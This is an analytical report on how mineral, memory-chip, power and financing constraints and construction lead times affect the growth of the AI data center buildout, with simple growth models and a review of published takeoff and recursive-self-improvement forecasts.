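Buyers can protect themselves against supply disruptions fairly cheaply. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier a total of less than $900 million a year. An idle one-gigawatt data center would lose that much in about six weeks. Building a separate supply chain for rare earth magnets would take about $60 billion over a decade, less than the cost of two such data centers. The United States announced its own stockpile, Project Vault, in early 2026.

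Building a refinery takes longer than filling a stockpile. Refining projects outside the dominant supplier cost at least 20% more to build, and some cost over 150% more. Only one or two companies make the equipment for purifying gallium to the highest grades. New plants in the United States and higher output in Malaysia helped reduce the dominant supplier's share of rare earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects that share to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. But planned refineries outside the dominant supplier could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths from new mines there, and planned magnet factories could use only a third.

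Home thinks gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to hold back data centers. That seems right for the next year or two, because China could stop deliveries within days. If the buildout doubles several more times, though, copper could become the harder problem. A few new plants could end the buildout's dependence on Chinese gallium, but supplying another 10 million tonnes of copper a year would take many large mines.

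### What AI has sped up

Investors are putting more venture capital into AI for finding and extracting minerals, according to the IEA, but there are few measured results so far. KoBold Metals, an American start-up, is the best-known explorer using AI to decide where to drill. It plans to start producing copper at Mingomba, a Zambian deposit that earlier explorers had found, in the early 2030s, around a decade after it bought into the project. That would be quick for the industry, but the rich ore and KoBold's wealthy backers also help.

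The 17-year average runs from discovery to production, so better exploration alone wouldn't shorten it. An average deposit discovered today would start producing in 2043. If AI halved the 12 years of drilling, studies and disputes that follow discovery, the mine would open in 2037, still too late for this decade's buildout. AI can help analyze drill samples and write environmental studies, but much of that time goes to negotiations and court cases.

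AI might also make scarce materials easier to replace. The British company Materials Nexus said in 2024 that it had used AI to design a rare-earth-free magnet in three months. Manufacturers still have to produce such a magnet cheaply and show that it lasts.

The clearest gains have come from existing mines. At Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, a machine learning model recommended settings for the mill and helped it process about 5% more ore in 2019. A 5% increase in output at every copper mine would add about 1.2 million tonnes of copper a year, slightly more than all data centers used in 2025. Many large mines already use similar software, though, so the remaining gain is probably smaller.

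## What shortages and rising prices have done to the buildout so far

Copper may hold back the buildout in the 2030s, but memory chips already ran short in 2026. Their prices soared, many data centers opened late, and investors began to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. These events let us compare the arguments about scarcity with what companies did.

### The price-and-quantity test

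As prices rise, the capacity that companies add each year should shrink or stop growing if scarce inputs severely limit the buildout, but keep growing if scarcity only makes each unit of capacity more expensive.

| | Yearly additions grow | Yearly additions shrink |
|---|---|---|
| **Input prices rise** | Demand is outrunning supply, and scarcity mostly raises costs | A scarce input is choking the buildout |
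| **Input prices fall** | Supply is catching up | Customers or investors want less |

These patterns can have other explanations. A large data center takes about two years to build, so the sites that opened in 2026 mostly reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025, before memory became expensive. Spending per gigawatt also rises when owners choose better chips, even if nothing is scarce. And although additions have grown, companies might have built far more without scarcity.

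### Memory prices

The shortage affects both DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips is a kind of DRAM. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off.

DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Together, these increases would make DRAM about 2.8 times as expensive as in the first quarter.

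Many buyers did not pay the full 40% increase in contract prices. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that the industry's third-quarter revenue rose 24.5% to more than $192 billion. If manufacturers also shipped more memory that quarter, the average price must have risen by less than 24.5%. Long-term agreements probably explain much of the difference. They cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

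Fear of future shortages also pushed prices up. Su (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that PC makers kept buying memory aggressively despite weak sales, because they expected even tighter supply in 2027.

DRAM output is still growing, but less of it reaches buyers without long-term contracts. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That forecast probably describes the supply left for these buyers rather than total production, since TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing.

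### Fewer phones and computers

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Phone and computer makers have had to raise prices and sell less.

| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone shipments | Down 14% | Down 12.6%, to 953 million |
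| Average phone price | Up 28.7% | Up 16.5%, to $682 |
| PC shipments | Down 13.9%, to 255 million | Down 11.2%, to 227 million |

Phones under $200 account for the whole decline IDC forecasts in phone shipments. It expects shipments of these phones to fall by about 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects total shipments to fall by only 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, partly because some models that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. The shortage therefore mainly affects people who can't afford an expensive phone.

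AI gained less memory from this than headlines suggest. If the 177 million phones and 41 million PCs that makers didn't sell in 2026 would have held 6 and 16 gigabytes of DRAM each, their absence would free up about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Each gigabyte of HBM takes the place of three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory, so that is enough for 1.5 to 2 million AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. In racks of 72, these chips would draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, about a tenth as much as all the AI chips that Patel expected manufacturers to make in 2026.

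By the same arithmetic, if people stopped buying phones and PCs, the memory freed up would equip roughly another 15 gigawatts of AI chips. That wouldn't double AI chip output, so most of the additional memory has to come from new factories and better manufacturing processes.

Manufacturers are expanding and moving to more advanced processes, but IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and some industry sources say 2029 or 2030. IDC's date is plausible. If Micron's factory near Syracuse took the two years to build that Patel expects, it would be finished in early 2028 and would then have to ramp up production. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound quickly even if AI demand cools.

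DRAM prices are already rising more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that together imply an increase of 8% to 31% over the year. This is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because TrendForce attributes the recent slowdown to price caps and to phone and PC makers that can't pay much more.

### Announced and finished data centers

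In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks energy projects, counted 190 gigawatts of large data centers that developers had announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of this in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the year's planned capacity would be late.

News outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of the year's American data centers faced delay or cancellation. But developers would still set a record if they opened only half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 on time. Nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so opening 8 gigawatts would increase annual additions by a third. Opening 70% of the planned capacity would increase them by almost 90%.

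Many of the announcements were never realistic. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of a developer that in June 2025 announced a 400-megawatt campus planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for partners and customers. According to the paper, satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 gigawatts in the United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, and a stable forecast doesn't prove that the buildings are getting finished.

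Other analysts still expect many delays. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next one to two years will open on time. In the past, about 72% of data centers due within a year opened on time, according to the American Public Power Association. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that builders are getting worse at meeting deadlines, because the Goldman Sachs forecast looks further ahead, and projects planned further ahead are more likely to slip.

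Satellite data on individual sites are a better check. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. The last column assumes that total power is 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 gigawatt | Computing equipment | Total |
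|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 megawatts | 1.6 gigawatts |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 megawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 megawatts | 1.1 gigawatts |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 megawatts | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 megawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |

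Microsoft's site was at least eight months behind the forecast and Meta's at least six. Part of Meta's shortfall arose because Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate in April after learning that they weren't for AI. Together, though, the five sites had about 5.7 gigawatts, more than the 5 gigawatts they would have had if each had just reached its milestone. These were the country's leading projects, so weaker developers may have done worse.

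### Why projects were late

Abilene shows how quickly a delayed site can recover. In April 2026, only about 200 megawatts of the site's computing equipment was running, and Epoch AI pushed back its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Seven months later, four times as much was running. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* reports that the first two buildings went up in record time but that power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

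Knuhtsen and colleagues document three other delays:

- In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to build 50 megawatts for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. The job took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast.
- In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific expanded its plans, ran into permit problems and redesigned the site for new Nvidia servers. Bad weather added to the delay, and the company missed its target for the end of 2025.
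- In New Mexico, Oracle's Project Jupiter couldn't get air permits for its gas turbines in time and switched to fuel cells in April 2026. These also need gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029.

More money might have helped DataOne get its equipment sooner, but it couldn't have bought a pipeline route for Oracle's site, which has by far the longest delay of the three.

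Power shortages have also delayed the use of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company could have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Generating power on site has caused problems too. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes developers who damaged their gas turbines and had to call power companies for help because they had no maintenance experts.

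The delays have come despite strong demand. In April 2026, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough servers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets for rented data centers was vacant in the first half of 2026. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in Abilene, Microsoft took the capacity.

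### More expensive per gigawatt, cheaper per calculation

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98% in 2026. If additions of data center capacity grow by between a third and almost 90%, as in the Sightline Climate scenarios, spending per gigawatt added rises by between 6% and 49%. This comparison is very rough, because the two sources cover different companies and some of the money pays for sites that will open later. But rising prices, rising spending per gigawatt and growing additions are what one would expect if scarcity mostly raises costs.

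The total computing power of chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if spending doubles, each unit of computing costs about 20% less than a year earlier. Better chips alone would normally have cut the cost by a third. On this rough estimate, shortages have slowed the fall in computing costs but not reversed it.

### Paying for the buildout

Companies in the production loop have to pay for outside inputs with revenue, borrowed money or new shares. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

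Suppose spending and cash flow both start at $730 billion a year and keep growing at those rates. After one year, the companies would need about $340 billion a year in outside funding, or 28% of their spending. After two years, they would need $1 trillion, or 48%. They have already started raising outside funding. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

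Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) gives the bond figure and reports the Bank's warning that AI financing is becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. If the customer's revenue is lower than expected, the chip maker loses a sale and part of its investment, and lenders to either company could lose money too.

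A loss of investor confidence would at first raise costs. If investors demanded a return two percentage points higher on a $38 billion data center, the owner would pay them up to $760 million more a year. That is about 10% of the site's annual capital cost, similar to the effect of tripling electricians' pay. But lenders can also refuse to lend at any interest rate, which would limit how much a company can build.

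Smaller companies would probably reach that limit first. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out developers with little cash. The Information called capital the "primary bottleneck" in the buildout when introducing a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI computing and are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

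The leading AI developers could still raise money in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August, using Anthropic as a case study, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Stocks then fell sharply. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Yet two weeks after the Nasdaq's drop, Anthropic raised about $81 billion, enough to build two one-gigawatt data centers, in the largest initial public offering on record.

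### Higher costs or doubts about revenue?

Higher input costs have made spending plans larger, and have changed them more than doubts about revenue have. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's average forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion. TrendForce estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If that share applies to the $730 billion, and memory cost 1.8 times what analysts had assumed in January, higher memory prices account for about $150 billion of the $245 billion increase. The remaining $95 billion or so would reflect plans to buy about 19% more than the January forecast assumed.

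Doubts about revenue have so far shown up mainly in share prices. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. It is too early to see the effect on data centers because companies had already ordered the equipment for sites due to open in 2027.

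Costs could start to crowd out construction in 2027. TrendForce expects the cloud companies' capital spending to grow another 50% and memory's share of it to reach 68%. Setting their total spending in 2025 at 100, these forecasts imply the following:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

All of the growth would go to memory, and spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall 9%. If processors and other equipment still delivered 49% more computing per dollar, that smaller budget would buy only about 35% more computing than in 2026.

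The memory budget suggests a similar limit. With the quarterly price increases above, DRAM would cost about 60% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. If flash prices rose equally fast, more than doubling memory spending would buy only about 37% more memory. The cloud companies would still add more computing each year, but growth would be far below the recent 2.5-fold rate.

That forecast dates from August and may be too pessimistic. It implies an extraordinary rise in memory's share of spending, and long-term price caps should protect the largest buyers from some of the rise in memory prices. They could also raise their budgets again, as they did in the first half of 2026, but by then they would rely much more on outside investors.

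## How much delays and fixed inputs would slow the loop

When memory becomes more expensive, each year's budget builds less. A long lead time slows growth even though the budget buys as much as before, because new capital arrives too late to help with the next round.

### Growth with a lead time

Suppose that in a year the loop's output can pay for new capital worth a fraction *r* of its existing stock. The loop spends all of that output on orders, which arrive *T* years later. Today's deliveries then depend on how big the loop was *T* years ago. If the stock grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−*gT*), so

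*g* = *r* × e^(−*gT*).

Here *g* is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment, so growth of 100% a year multiplies the stock by 2.7. Because *g* is on both sides, it is easiest to find by trial and error. With *r* = 1 and a two-year lead time, a guess of 40% makes the right-hand side 45%, and a guess of 45% makes it 41%. The two sides are equal at 43%.

The last column of the table uses the earlier, more cautious figures from American manufacturing. Subtracting the rate of wear from the right-hand side accounts for wear.

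| Lead time | Growth rate (*r* = 1, no wear) | Doubling time | Doubling time (*r* = 0.5, 10% wear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 57% | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 43% | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 27% | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 years | 17% | 4.0 years | 7.3 years |

A five-year lead time cuts the growth rate by almost three-quarters, but the loop still doubles every 2.6 years. No delay can stop growth by itself, because the equation has a positive solution for the growth rate as long as the loop makes more capital than it loses to wear.

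Delay slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. An industry that would grow 10% a year without delay still grows 8.4% with a two-year lead time, because it was almost as big two years ago. In the loop with *r* = 1, once the lead time exceeds about 2.7 years, shortening it by a tenth speeds growth more than raising *r* by a tenth.

The equation also suggests that the current buildout is far from reproducing itself. Spending on AI chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 53%. For the loop to grow that fast on its own, *r* would have to be 1.6 if the average lead time were the 2.1 years that a gigawatt site takes to build. That is more than three times the figure for American manufacturing. Even with an average lead time of one year, *r* would have to be 0.9. The buildout has probably grown this fast because investors and other industries supplied money, workers and factory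 space that the loop didn't produce.

### Can growth still accelerate?

In the boldest forecasts, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how a lead time limits this acceleration. The paper studies AI that improves AI research. Its term for the time one round of this feedback loop takes is the "generation time". Many models treat the feedback as instantaneous, which lets AI's capability become infinite on a particular date. That can't happen with a fixed generation time. If a round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

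Growth could still be faster than exponential. If a loop grew 2-fold in the first round, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three, it would end up almost 33,000 times its original size. With two-year rounds, that would take eight years.

Davidson and Hadshar's model of robots that build robots can fit any number of doublings into six years, because the doubling time keeps halving. Ord's argument implies that the time to build a factory would have to keep shrinking too. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. That minimum might be very short for software, but for chip factories it depends on how quickly concrete cures and engineers can install and test machines.

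### When an input can't be replaced

Even a loop with a five-year lead time grows quickly compared with one that depends on an irreplaceable input. Suppose the supply of that input grows 3% a year and each unit of computing always needs the same amount of it. At first, the loop can grow faster than 3% by taking the input from other users. Once it uses the entire supply, it can grow only 3% a year and takes 23 years to double.

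The table shows what happens to a loop with *r* = 1 that starts out using 5% of the supply.

| Lead time | Time until the loop uses all of the input | Loop's size by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 22 times its starting size |
| 2 years | 7.6 years | 25 times |
| 5 years | 12.7 years | 29 times |

A longer lead time postpones the limit by years but hardly changes how big the loop is when it gets there.

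Using the input more efficiently helps for as long as builders keep finding savings. If its supply grows 3% a year and the amount needed per unit of computing falls 20% a year, the loop can grow 29% a year (1.03 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.29).

Partial substitutes can help even more. Suppose the input makes up 5% of cost and its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 1. After the loop has grown 100 times as much as the input, it still grows at 79% of its original rate, since 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79. Its growth rate halves only after it has grown a million times as much as the input. With an elasticity well below 1, growth falls toward 3% much sooner.

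Partial automation raises the limit only once, by a factor of ten if robots take over 90% of electricians' work. If robots can do all of it, electrical work becomes another input the loop produces for itself. The supply of electrical work then grows at a rate that depends on how many robots the loop can build and how long they take to arrive, as in the lead-time equation.

### Ordering ahead

The lead-time equation assumes that the loop pays for everything when it orders. A buyer who pays a deposit can order more. Suppose everything takes five years to arrive, but the loop pays 15% up front and 85% on delivery. With *r* = 1, the equation becomes

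1 = *g* × (0.85 + 0.15 × e^(5*g*)),

and growth rises from 27% to 45% a year. Suppliers or their lenders have to pay for the work in the meantime.

Growth also recovers if only a few inputs are slow. If 5% of the loop's capital takes five years to arrive and the rest takes one, growth is 48%, even if builders pay for everything in advance. But they have to order the slow 5% four years before the rest, when they can only guess how much they will need.

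Running steps in parallel shortens the delay. If a developer cuts a five-year project to three years by applying for its permits and grid connection at the same time, growth rises from 27% to 35%. But the developer may have to pay for studies or equipment for a site that never gets approval.

Misjudging future demand can be very expensive. For example, a company that adds one gigawatt of data centers this year and expects its additions to grow 2.5-fold a year would order 6.25 gigawatts for delivery in two years. If demand supports growth of only 1.7-fold a year, the company will need just 2.9 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 3.4 gigawatts will have cost about $128 billion.

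The company could greatly reduce this risk by ordering only the electrical systems early. Any surplus would then cost at most $17 billion, and the following year's construction would use it up. Surplus chips would lose about a third of their value in that year, so it makes sense to order cheap equipment with long lead times early and expensive chips as late as possible.

Investors may not want to take even the smaller risk. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that investors would fund the buildout in steps, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. Bigger steps also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a $300 billion investment might require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

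Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time. At its growth rate at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so a single longer wait would explain only about two years of the five-year delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating from one step to the next.

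So far, investors have been less patient than this. The article forecast that Meta's Hyperion site would exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to have enough computing by January 2028 to need about 2.3 gigawatts if it used chips like those in Colossus 2. Newer chips will need less power, but the site still appears to be well ahead of the article's forecast.

### Models of the whole economy

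Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training the less capable one.

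In the best-guess scenario, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human effort alone and five if AI helps with research and production. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median was three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

In the model, bottlenecks come from tasks that AI can't yet do and tasks that always need machines or buildings. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces part of this approach to Aghion, Jones and Jones. Davidson's "wild guess" was that, if nobody built more physical capital, unlimited AI capable of all cognitive work would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

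These bottlenecks have little effect on the headline result. Davidson ranked seven assumptions by their effect on the speed of the transition. The computing needed to train the most capable AI came first, and the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks came sixth. The main reason may be that the model measures what AI could do rather than what anyone has built with it. It also leaves out delays in deploying AI. After allowing for them, Davidson kept a median estimate of three years for the transition but put a 10% chance on it taking more than 20.

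One of the model's physical assumptions already looks too cautious. Davidson expected worldwide spending on computing for AI to double about every three years once investors recognized AI's potential, but spending on AI chips has recently doubled about every 16 months.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, includes more physical limits. Computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year. Waste heat eventually caps total computing at roughly 150 million times today's level, so the cap won't matter this decade. Land and natural resources can be in fixed supply, but their elasticity of substitution with other inputs is 1, so they slow growth only mildly.

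The model also makes rapid expansion expensive. Adding an amount *I* to a stock *K* of ordinary capital costs

*I* + *a* × *I*² ÷ (2*K*),

where *a* sets how quickly the extra cost rises. If *a* is one year, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 5% more than the normal price, and doubling it costs 50% more. The penalty for chips rises more steeply.

Even so, the model produces very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50% to 70%. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that:

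- investors doubt how much AI can automate
- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research
- workers can't move to new tasks

With all three changes, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% near full automation.

Potlogea and Ho don't trust the model's exact numbers. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the ideal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, while Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 was about 3% of that. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* acknowledges that the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data.

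GATE's results are weak evidence about lead times, because the model treats building faster mainly as an extra cost. With enough money, its planner can expand at almost any speed, but a real developer can pay more for an electrical transformer and still have to wait for it. Epoch AI's article on lead times also notes that GATE doesn't explicitly model steps that have to happen one after another.

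### Newer models and forecasts

Recent models focus on AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing or human labor, given possible shortages of researchers, data, and chips for experiments. For that to happen, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising.

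If that estimate is right, AI research still needs more chips to keep accelerating, so delays in building data centers and chip factories matter more. But Cunningham and colleagues consider both their data and their model very uncertain. They say power, capital and regulation could slow progress, but they don't estimate how much each would.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, takes as given that computing doubles every six months, close to OpenAI's recent pace. In its model, quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of progress, but better AI also makes research more productive. Under these assumptions, going from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months.

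If hardware growth slowed so that computing doubled every nine months, the transition would take about 21 months according to the same equations. With no new chips at all, it would take about 32. A delay in the physical buildout would lengthen the transition by months rather than decades, as long as the paper is right that AI makes research up to ten times as fast on the same chips.

That assumption is close to the main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil is doubtful mainly because AI may not be able to improve itself very far on a fixed supply of chips and data.

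Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Dwarkesh Patel is closer to Kokotajlo and expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how fast data centers or power plants will multiply. But the dates affect which delays matter. Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027. If it does, it will run mostly on chips and sites that companies have already ordered, because a gigawatt data center started now would open in early 2029. If full automation comes in 2040, the loop has time for about six rounds of data center construction before then, and cutting the lead time by a year would allow many more.
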